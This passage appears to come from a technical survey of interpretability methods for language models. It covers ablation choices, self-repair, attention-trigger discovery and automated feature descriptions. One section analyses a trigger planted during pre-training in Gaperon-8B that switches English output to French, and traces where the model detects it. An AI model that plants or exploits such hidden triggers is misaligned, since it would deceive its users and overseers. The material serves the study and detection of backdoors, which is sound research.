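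For example, an always-on component with b = 2 and g = 0 may have a reader that uses it on only 1 percent of inputs. Zero-ablation then lowers the logit by 2 on those inputs and has no effect on the rest. Mean-ablation changes nothing, because the component's output always equals its mean of 2. A gated component with b = 0 and g = 2, a constant reading strength of 1, and a trigger on 1 percent of inputs gives the same zero-ablation results. But its mean output is 0.02, so mean-ablation lowers the logit by 1.98 when the trigger is present and raises it by 0.02 when it is absent.

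The table adds the other two cases, with the condition again holding on 1 percent of inputs. The default-on component has b = 2 and g = −2, so its mean output is 1.98. Each cell gives the change in the logit, first without the condition and then with it.

| Case | Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation | Resample-ablation, 99% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output, constant effect | −2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
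| Constant output, context-dependent reader | 0 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gated output | 0 / −2 | +0.02 / −1.98 | 0 / −2 |
| Default-on output | −2 / 0 | −0.02 / +1.98 | 0 / +2 |

Zero- and mean-ablation together distinguish all four cases, but only if the researcher reports results separately for inputs with and without the condition. The gated component's changes under mean-ablation cancel to exactly zero when averaged over all inputs. The test set also has to include inputs with the condition.

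The reference set matters just as much. If every reference input contains the trigger, the gated component's mean output is 2, so mean-ablation has no effect on triggered inputs and the component looks constant. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, because the best constant for a set of triggered inputs is b + g.

The formulas assume that later components respond in proportion to the output they read, and many do not. If the trigger appears on half the reference inputs, the gated component's mean output is 1, although it only writes 0 or 2. Replacing its output with that mean would turn a later neuron with a threshold of 0.5 on for every input, and one with a threshold of 1.5 off for every input. Resample-ablation avoids this problem because it inserts only 0 or 2.

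Li and Janson also propose a version of their method that fits a few constants instead of one and uses whichever gives the lowest loss on each input. This version could test for a switch directly. If one constant does a lot of damage and two do almost none, the component probably has two states that matter. However, picking the better constant after seeing the loss gives the model some help with the answer. Choosing each input's constant in advance, based on the suspected trigger, would be stricter.

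### A head that mattered only under zero-ablation

The methods can disagree completely, as they did in an experiment on Gemma 2 2B. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 12 and found a feature that responds when a word appears for the second time. Detecting this repetition is part of *induction*, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" when it sees "A" again. The researcher ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences of this form.

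Setting the output of head 3 (L12H3) to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 percent, far more than zeroing any other reported head. Replacing that output with its mean raised the activation by 7 percent. Under mean-ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature's activation by more than about 14 percent. Ablating head 6, however, reduced a related feature's activation by about 30 percent with either method.

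One explanation is that head 3 makes a real but constant contribution, perhaps by always writing a vector that helps to activate the feature, while the information about which word has repeated comes from elsewhere. The other is that the apparent contribution is an artefact. The model never saw this head write zero during training, so the disruption itself may have caused the feature's activation to fall. The researcher favoured the second explanation, but the two results fit the first equally well.

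Scaling the mean down in steps could help to separate the two explanations. The researcher would replace the head's output with 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent of its mean. If the contribution is real and the feature responds in proportion, the change in the feature should follow a straight line from +7 to −57 percent, reaching −25 percent at half the mean. If the damage comes from an abnormal output, the change should stay near +7 percent until the output leaves its normal range and then drop suddenly.

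A bend in the line would not be conclusive, because this autoencoder kept only the 100 strongest features at each token, and a feature can drop out of that group abruptly. A useful second test would be to add a random vector, of the same length as the head's mean output, to the head's normal output. If that also cut the feature by about half, the direction of the mean output probably didn't matter.

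The mean came from the same artificial sequences, so it may include some of what the head writes in response to repetition. A mean from ordinary text would show whether the output is constant in general or only on these sequences. The result also comes from one layer of one model, and the researcher did not try resample-ablation. The result shows that zero-ablation alone could not establish what the head does, but not that the head is tonic.

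### How much the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small. They used the standard indirect object identification task, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero-ablation, 18 percent as much as resample-ablation and 33 percent as much as mean-ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information about the input.

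The methods also ranked the components differently. Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, the standard for comparison, was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean- and resample-ablation, and 0.59 for zero-ablation. But optimal ablation preserves any constant contribution by design, so a researcher looking for tonic components still needs zero-ablation or a series of scaled means.

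By the formulas above, the gap between the zero- and mean-ablation results is the reading strength times the mean output, so the two methods should agree when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern for units involved in grammar. The correlation between the two methods' results was at least 0.988 in five model families with average activations very close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero. The test was rough because it replaced every unit with a single average taken over all units.

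Zero-ablation and mean-ablation can also give similar results because a component matters mainly for how its output varies. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero-ablating five heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on school maths problems by 41 percent, and mean-ablating them lowered it by 36 percent. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 percent. Mean-ablation preserves a head's constant contribution, so losing that contribution can't explain most of the 41 percent drop.

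Zero-ablation has a less obvious problem, which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make precise. They studied pairs of statements, one true and one false, and measured any replacement value r on a common scale:

dose = 2·(m − r)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the component's two outputs and Δ is its output on the partner statement minus its output on the current one. A dose of +1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes well past the "false" value. On the false statement, the dose is +2, which makes the normal signal stronger. The researcher intended to remove the neuron in both cases but reversed its signal in one and exaggerated it in the other.

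### When later components compensate

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later parts of the model may compensate for the loss, an effect called *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one whole attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could have trained the model to compensate.

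Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect.

The direct effect is the amount a component adds directly to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 directly, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In a million tokens of varied text, self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

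This variation makes it harder to tell constant components from gated ones. A head might write the same vector and have the same direct effect everywhere, yet seem to matter only in some contexts because later components compensate for its removal in the others.

The best-studied example is the "Mary and John" task, in which three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads had raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

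The remedy is *joint ablation*. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers instead ablated other groups of three heads at similar depths that did similar damage when removed, the score fell to 0.40, so finding the backups depended on which heads were removed.

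These backup heads look like gated components whose trigger is the failure of other heads. Ahmad and colleagues argue that in much self-repair, a later component instead constantly counteracts an earlier one, in proportion to the earlier one's signal. If one head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, as if another component had started adding 0.7. A head that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict can produce this result.

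Reducing the earlier signal in steps can distinguish a backup that switches on from a constant counterweight. The backup should stay at its resting value until the signal falls far enough, while the counterweight's response should follow a straight line. In four models judging statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later units tested responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the responses at intermediate levels with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. On the "Mary and John" task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

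This is strong evidence that some apparent backups are always active, but it covers only two tasks, and three of the ten heads did not fit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response when the researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Suppression of copying nearly disappeared, as the counterweight account predicts, while the net contribution of the backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce that growth, so the backups seem to respond to a less direct effect of the removal. When a component "switches on" after an ablation, repeating the test in small steps would help establish whether it is gated.

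### Normalisation and entropy neurons

Some self-repair involves no later component at all. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda write the result for a last-layer head as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·(original logit) + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect).

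If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

They checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale factor fell on 100 percent of those tokens under zero-ablation, 99 percent under mean-ablation and 91 percent under resample-ablation. Across several models, normalisation compensated for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, although they treat that figure as a rough guide. Ahmad and colleagues attributed no more than 4.5 percent of the compensation they examined to normalisation. Their intervention swapped a signal for its opposite, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

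The usual remedy is to freeze the normalisation factor at its value from the unaltered run. In work by Gong and colleagues, this raised the score for finding backup heads from 0.94 to 0.98. But freezing also hides components that work by changing that factor, such as *entropy neurons*. Entropy here means how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The GPT-2 neuron described earlier, which writes in a direction that the conversion to logits almost removes, is an entropy neuron.

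Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured how much of entropy neurons' effect depends on normalisation. They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and recorded the change in the model's loss, first letting the normalisation factor change and then holding it fixed. Fixing the factor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

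Mean-ablating entropy neurons had an effect, so they must do more than add a constant bias to the residual stream, the role Katz and Belinkov had earlier suggested for them. Stolfo and colleagues also found that entropy neurons make the model less confident when it continues a repeated passage, so at least part of the neurons' activity depends on context. To avoid missing such neurons, a researcher should run each ablation both with and without a frozen normalisation factor and report both results.

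### Controls

Even a well-chosen replacement can mislead if the code applies it to the wrong part of the model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing implementation that zeroed part of an attention block's output after the block had mixed its heads together. This removed a slice of every head's contribution instead of removing one head. On a copying task in GPT-2 Small, the results had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

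With the correct method, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for heads in 1,000 random sets of five and 0.05 for sets also matched by layer. The five heads clearly mattered more than most, but it was less clear that they mattered for copying in particular. The difference between their effects on copying and arithmetic was not statistically significant, and a larger sample weakened it further.

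The choice of measure also affected these results. GPT-2 Small got every arithmetic problem wrong even with nothing removed, so its accuracy could not fall, but the log-probability of the right answer could. To decide whether a component is constant or gated, we would also match random controls by the length of the vectors they write, because zeroing a long vector changes the normalisation factor more than zeroing a short one, whatever the vector represents.

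An effect that survives these controls still does not show what the component contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied an attention head that helps a Qwen model add and subtract times. After the head was removed, restoring its normal output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. If the head carried the instruction to add, copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, but copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head probably carried general information about the prompt.

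### Causal head gating

Testing heads one at a time is slow and misses their interactions. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) adjust every head in a model at once. They multiply each head's output by a coefficient between 0 and 1, then fit the coefficients so that the model predicts the correct text for a task as well as possible. The model's weights stay unchanged.

A coefficient near 1 could mean that the head is necessary for the task or only that it does no harm. To tell these apart, the researchers fit the coefficients twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. If a head's coefficient stays near 1 both times, the head helps with the task. If it stays near 0 both times, the head interferes with the task, and if it follows the push, the head is irrelevant.

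The researchers call these coefficients "gates", but they are the experimenter's controls, not switches inside the model. Each has a single value for all inputs in the task, whereas a gated component changes its output from one input to another. A tonic head that the task needs and a gated head that switches on for every prompt in the task would both get coefficients near 1. The method also scales a head's output towards zero, so it shares the weakness of zero-ablation:

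G·a(x) = G·b + G·g·T(x).

The coefficient G shrinks the constant part and the triggered part together. Keeping the mean and scaling only the variation around it would show whether the task depends on that variation.

The fitted coefficients show how much a head's importance depends on the other heads. Nam and colleagues repeated the fit ten times for each of four Llama 3 models and three types of task. In the smallest model, 72 percent of heads helped with grammar problems in at least one run, but only 1.2 percent did so in all ten. The set of helpful heads was more stable for maths problems, where 38 percent helped in every run. Many different groups of heads can apparently handle the grammar problems, so a head that looks irrelevant in one fit may be essential in another. The model and the task were the same in every run, so a trigger in the text cannot explain that difference.

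## Finding the condition that switches a component on

Ablation can show that a component's output varies and that the variation matters, but not what the output varies with. To find the trigger condition T(x), a researcher has to guess it and then try to disprove the guess. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Look at broad data | Which conditions are worth testing | Whether any of them causes the activity |
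| Write minimal pairs | That one change in the text changes the activity | Whether the effect holds outside the template |
| Sweep one property | Where the condition starts and stops | Limits that depend on a second property |
| Patch queries and keys separately | Which side of the attention score carries the condition | Which earlier component wrote it |
| Remove the condition | That the component needs it in these inputs (necessity) | Whether it is enough |
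| Supply the condition alone | That it is enough in these inputs (sufficiency) | Whether other triggers exist |

### A guess from broad data

The search starts with the component's activity profile, sampled over the whole range of activation. For attention heads, Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a viewer that shows where a head attends across many texts, lists the tokens most involved, and plots the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they vary most. For the head that handles line widths, split words and years, all three plots showed a separate cluster for each behaviour, so it made sense to look for three conditions instead of one. The researchers use these plots only to generate guesses, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention.

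Another head, in the middle layers, was harder to understand. The tokens most involved were mainly place names, with some names of people and teams, but the individual examples made little sense. The head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In another text, it attended from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The Kidd example was a hint that the head connects things that do not belong together.

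A guess about the condition also has to be precise enough to be proven wrong. Luger and colleagues could not confirm their account of the multiple-choice head because "content the model has marked as relevant" was too vague to test on new examples. A better description would let someone who has never seen the head predict whether it will be active on any given text.

### Minimal pairs and sweeps

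The researchers wrote their own sentences to test the head that seemed to connect mismatched places and people. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. A head with no preference would do so about 20 percent of the time. The four matching cities in each sentence serve as a comparison for the foreign one.

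When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the puzzling text about a trip to Zambia, attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. This is consistent with the idea that the head responds to a place that doesn't fit its surroundings, although the odd place attends to another token here, whereas it received the attention in the 185 sentences.

The other 51 African countries, used as a control, had a median attention of 0.27, well above Zambia's 0.08 but far below the original 0.87. Attention weights compress differences near 0 and 1, so a fairer scale is ln(p/(1 − p)), the gap between this position's score and the combined score of all the others. The gap is 1.9 for Ivory Coast, −1.0 for the median country and −2.4 for Zambia. About two-thirds of the fall therefore occurs when a typical country replaces Ivory Coast, whether or not that country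 matches the text. "A country other than the one under discussion" is at best part of the trigger. The head's examples from ordinary text also support this, since some do not involve places at all and others link places from one region with no odd one out.

The researchers found the line-width head's cut-off at 1986 with a sweep, which varies one property through its whole range. Spot checks would probably have missed it. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, into "1" and three more digits, and only 13 of these years come after the cut-off. Ten years chosen at random from this range would all fall within the cut-off 88 percent of the time. The researchers used one fixed prompt, and the cut-off might be different in another.

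Changing one property at a time can also miss conditions that involve two. If a component needs both A and B, adding just one to a neutral text leaves it off, but removing either from a text that contains both switches it off. If either A or B is enough, adding one to a neutral text switches the component on, but removing one from a text that contains both leaves it on. Tests should therefore start from both an active and an inactive example.

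### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Once a researcher knows which texts activate a head, the next task is to find which internal signals make it attend. Kamath and colleagues write the residual stream at the attending position and at the attended position as sums of sparse features. The attention score before softmax then becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ qᵢ · kⱼ · Mᵢⱼ + remaining terms.

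Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the attending position and kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the attended position. Mᵢⱼ measures how well the head's query and key weights match the two features' directions. If the two features have activations of 2 and 3 and Mᵢⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The remaining terms come from the autoencoder's fixed bias and from whatever the features don't reconstruct. The researchers call this decomposition *query-key attribution*.

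One head's attention score can depend on two separate conditions and also include a constant. In a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends with a later "Aunt Mary", two kinds of feature pair raised the score independently. One matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and the other matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The query-side bias also interacted with features for names in general, so these heads attend more to names in any context.

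Attribution can reveal a condition that is hard to see in the text. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although no word had repeated. The feature pair with the strongest attribution matched a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was responding to the rhyme.

### Patching queries and keys separately

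Attribution only describes a score, so the researcher still has to intervene. Suppose a head's score is 8 in a text with the trigger and 0 in a matched text without it. The researcher can combine the query from one text with the key from the other. If the query from the trigger text still scores 8 with the key from the matched text, and the reverse combination scores 0, the condition is in the query. If both combinations score 0, the head needs a signal in both the query and the key.

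Kamath and colleagues changed query features and key features separately in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model normally answers "grand". When they suppressed "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads, the model began to produce "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect, so this condition depends more on the queries. In their experiment on the name "Sally", they had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated. When they froze the attention of all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough.

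The last step is to find where the signal comes from. In the text about Zambia, attribution showed that a head attended from "Ivory" to "a" partly because a Zambia-related feature was active at "a". The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, and the only earlier word that does is "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues searched for heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found an earlier head that writes exactly the features the later head reads. The trigger was therefore a feature that one head wrote and another read, which a list of tokens would not have revealed. Removing only that contribution from the later head's key would test the link directly.

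One head in GPT-2 Small attends from a word to others in its category, such as from "cat" to "dog", but not from "cat" to another "cat". Mean-ablating the components before it showed that its attention depends on the token embeddings and the first feed-forward block, and hardly at all on word position or the earlier attention layer, so the words themselves determine where this head attends.

### Why one explained example is not a rule

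The attributions for individual years paired "current token is 1" with the three digits that followed. This pairing was correct for each example but also fit every year up to 1999, so it didn't reveal the limit at 1986. An attribution identifies the features that produced one score, but not which other inputs would score high, whether through the same features or different ones.

Attributions also explain scores, whereas the head's output depends on attention weights, and each weight depends on the scores of all positions. If a feature pair gives one position a score of 5 and the sink scores 4, the position gets 73 percent of the attention. If a third position scores 8, the pair still contributes 5, but the first position's share falls to 5 percent. A head can implement "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher than B, and Luger and colleagues note that they cannot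 see such logic when they study one pair of positions at a time.

Different examples may even share no features. For the multiple-choice head, the query feature for a multiple-choice answer was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. To find out whether such cases have anything in common, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. Many of these also marked content as relevant, although they point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. The weights can therefore suggest how a rule extends beyond the examples.

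In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) use model weights to build rules for features in the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention heads. Each rule combines two numbers, one for how strongly an earlier word attracts attention and one for whether attending to it raises or lowers the output feature. If both are positive, the rule is a "skip-gram", such as "If" followed later by "then". About 100 such rules describe most features well, though less well in later layers. The test compared the 100 examples that activated each feature most strongly with 100 that did not activate it, so it did not cover weak activations.

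They also found *absence rules*, in which a distracting word draws attention away and lowers the feature's activation. One feature activates at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but is suppressed if the text contains "twitter". In the first layer, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word before texts that activated a feature, and more copies reduced the activation further. At least a quarter of features had a possible distractor. Someone who reads only the texts that activate a feature most strongly is unlikely to discover such a rule, because nothing has suppressed the feature in them. Other features depend on how many times a word has appeared. One is more active when "games" has appeared several times, so a minimal pair with a single "games" could miss the condition.

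### Removing the condition and supplying it

To test necessity, the researcher removes the suspected condition from inputs on which the component is active and checks whether the component turns off. If it stays on, the guess may still be right, because a second trigger may be present. To test sufficiency, the researcher adds the condition to inputs that lack it and checks whether the component turns on. The rest of the text might contribute, so this test needs several unrelated texts. In the Zambia case, the researcher would add the Zambia feature at neutral words in texts unrelated to Africa.

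Both tests work on features as well as text. In the question about World War II, Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" features in the keys for the right option, which tests necessity. In other runs, they raised these features for a wrong option to see whether that could change the answer.

One experiment, using the question "The color of a banana is yellow?", combined the two tests. Some heads attend when two facts agree and others when they clash. On the query side, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one at the same time. The first group of heads attended less, the second group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The combined change was therefore sufficient, but the experiment doesn't show whether weakening "yellow" or adding "red" would have been enough alone. Changing "No" to "Yes" took larger interventions. Their size matters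 because a feature well above its usual range may activate a component that it would never activate in ordinary text.

### A trigger planted in advance

These methods are hard to judge when nobody knows the true trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a trigger during pre-training. The trigger, three Latin words (nine tokens), makes the model continue an English text in French.

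The researchers compared English prompts followed by the trigger, the same prompts without it, and the same prompts followed by the trigger's nine tokens in random order, to control for the presence of the tokens. For each prompt, they subtracted the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French ones. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.7 without it and −0.5 with the scrambled tokens. The French average was higher on 98 percent of triggered prompts and 12 percent of scrambled ones.

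A gentler control, which rearranged the three words but left each word intact, gave a different result. Four of the five new orders still worked at least 96 percent of the time, compared with 98.9 percent for the original. The fifth, complete reversal, worked 70 percent of the time. The model therefore learned a broader condition than the phrase its developers planted. A researcher who ran only the token-level scramble could easily have concluded that the exact sequence was necessary.

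To find where the model detects the trigger, the researchers corrupted the trigger's embeddings and restored single activations from the triggered run. They measured

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted),

where each term is the French-minus-English logit difference. The signal reached the last token position gradually, over layers 3 to 7. No head recovered more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. With scrambled tokens, all 128 heads tested in layers 3 to 6 had effects near zero. The small figures do not mean that these heads are unimportant, because each test restored one head while the others still lacked the trigger. If the model needs contributions from several heads, none will look sufficient alone.

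The signal remained at the last position from layer 8 to layer 30, but no component clearly strengthened it. Classifiers trained to tell French from English labelled the state at that position as English through most of the middle and later layers. The last feed-forward block then produced about 62 percent of the effect on the output. Someone searching the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the trigger.

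Replacing the state at the last position, at any layer, removed the French output almost completely. This was bound to happen in the final layers, since the model predicts the next token from that position. The result in the early and middle layers is more informative, because it means that later layers did not recover the trigger by attending to its words again. The replacement also damaged the model's general ability, so the test shows that the signal passes through this position, but not that anything there is specific to the trigger.

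The type of corruption affected the early-layer results. Random noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text in six of ten cases. The researchers therefore repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 47 percent of the effect with ordinary words but 1 percent with noise, because noise had left the next layers with nothing usable to combine. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

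### Automated descriptions and their scores

A model can have too many features for people to test by hand, so researchers often use a language model to describe each feature's trigger from examples. A second language model then scores the description. In *simulation*, it predicts the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In *detection*, it judges only whether a passage activates the feature, and in *fuzzing*, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection and fuzzing take about a seventeenth of the time of simulation, and their combined score has a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. At that correlation, many features rank well on one measure and poorly on the other.

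The same work reports that descriptions based only on the strongest examples are too narrow, while those based on uniformly sampled examples are too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activation range. It tests the descriptions on separate texts, including difficult negatives, the nearest automated equivalent of a minimal pair, in which a similar feature is active but the one being described is not.

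A good score does not guarantee that the scorer used the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for features of GPT-2 Small. The incorrect passages had 3.6 highlighted tokens on average and the correct ones 1.9. A rule that only counted highlights reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions. The language models may not have used this shortcut, but their score cannot rule it out. Scoring the same passages with another feature's description would provide a baseline. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, so scores from different pipelines are not comparable.

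A stricter test is to write new text from the description and check whether it activates the component. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), two labels plausibly summarized the examples but did not describe sufficient conditions for activation. Text based on the label "web development instructions" did not activate the feature at all, while text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but its real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

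Some systems automate the whole cycle of guessing and testing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that forms three to five hypotheses about a component, chooses experiments and revises its hypotheses after each round. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It then scores its description of the feature on seven measures and rewrites it. For one feature, it replaced a description about knowledge of technology with one about informal French.

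A rewritten description ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each original had up to four rewrites. With four, one of the rewrites would rank first 80 percent of the time even if all five descriptions were equally good. Twelve negative texts are also too few to detect some errors reliably. If a feature is active on 5 percent of the texts that its description excludes, it will be inactive on all 12 more than half the time, and the error will go undetected.

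*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes attention heads with short Python programs instead of sentences. Each program predicts a head's attention pattern from the text, and its score is the overlap between the predicted and real patterns divided by their combined area. On simple children's stories, the best program for each head scored an average of 69 percent in GPT-2 Small and 79 percent in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

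This score can be high for a gated head even if the program leaves out the head's trigger. Suppose a head attends to the first token 95 percent of the time and to a real match otherwise. The program "always attend to the first token" would score about 90 percent. Programs of this kind did fit many GPT-2 heads. Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the models with their programs, starting with the best-fitting heads. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this worked no better than deleting the heads until about a quarter of them had been replaced, probably because the best-fitting heads were mostly dormant. For a gated head, the score would be more useful if it were calculated only on tokens where the head is active.

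### Learning on which inputs a part matters

The methods so far start with a component and search for its trigger. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, learn both together. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small network learns to predict each part's *causal importance* g(x), a number between 0 and 1, for every input. During training, they multiply each part by

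m = g(x) + (1 − g(x))·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training penalises changes in the model's output and also penalises high importance. A part therefore keeps a high value only on inputs where the model needs it. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

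Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They used random reductions and also searched for the combinations of reductions that did the most damage. The model used about 10,000 parts, of which roughly 205 mattered at any one token.

The harsher test, which lets unimportant parts be present or absent in any combination, helps researchers move from single examples to general rules. Without it, a decomposition could invent a separate part for every training text, mark that part as important only there, and reproduce the model's output perfectly. Such a decomposition would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. Under the test, the parts that explain one text should not disrupt the explanation of another, so the researcher can merge the two explanations.

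A few parts of a model can be enough to produce an output without being the whole mechanism. In the phrase "The princess lost her crown", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586, and six parts alone raised this to 0.895. When the researchers searched for the most damaging combination of the other parts and restored it, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts withstood a similar search much better, keeping the probability at 0.443. The full decomposition's output stayed fairly close to the original after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, but not after 160. The researchers do not know how much robustness the explanations need.

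The learned values can separate the constant and conditional parts of an attention score. In the model's second layer, one part of the query weights mattered on 96.7 percent of tokens and one part of the key weights on 99.8 percent. Together they directed attention to recent tokens. The same query part also interacted with a key part that mattered on only 16 percent of tokens, mostly punctuation and line breaks. Because the query part was nearly always on, the condition for attending to a punctuation mark came from the key.

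A component can also be active without having any effect. Another query part was strongly active on most forms of "to be" and on verbs such as "seem", but it usually mattered only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. In "he was", it was active but had no effect because no key matched it. A researcher who looked only at its activity would have called it a verb detector. Together, the query part and its matching key act as a crude detector for "it is" and similar phrases, but they also respond when the "it" belongs to an earlier, unrelated sentence.

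## A worked case: the signal that opens label reading in few-shot prompts

Language models can pick up a simple task from examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt labels sentences about food "foo" and praise for films and books "bar", then ends with a new sentence about food, followed by an arrow. A capable model continues with "foo", although it never learned that meaning of the word in training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters do this. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and the results here are for that model unless another is named.

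With one example per class, the model gives the right label about 20 percent of the time. Accuracy rises to 60 to 80 percent with two examples per class and 96 percent with six. A label that appears only once is still retrieved correctly if the other labels in the prompt repeat, so retrieval can't depend on the number of examples of that label. Gao and Gao suspected that the model checks whether any label has appeared twice, and looks up labels only if one has.

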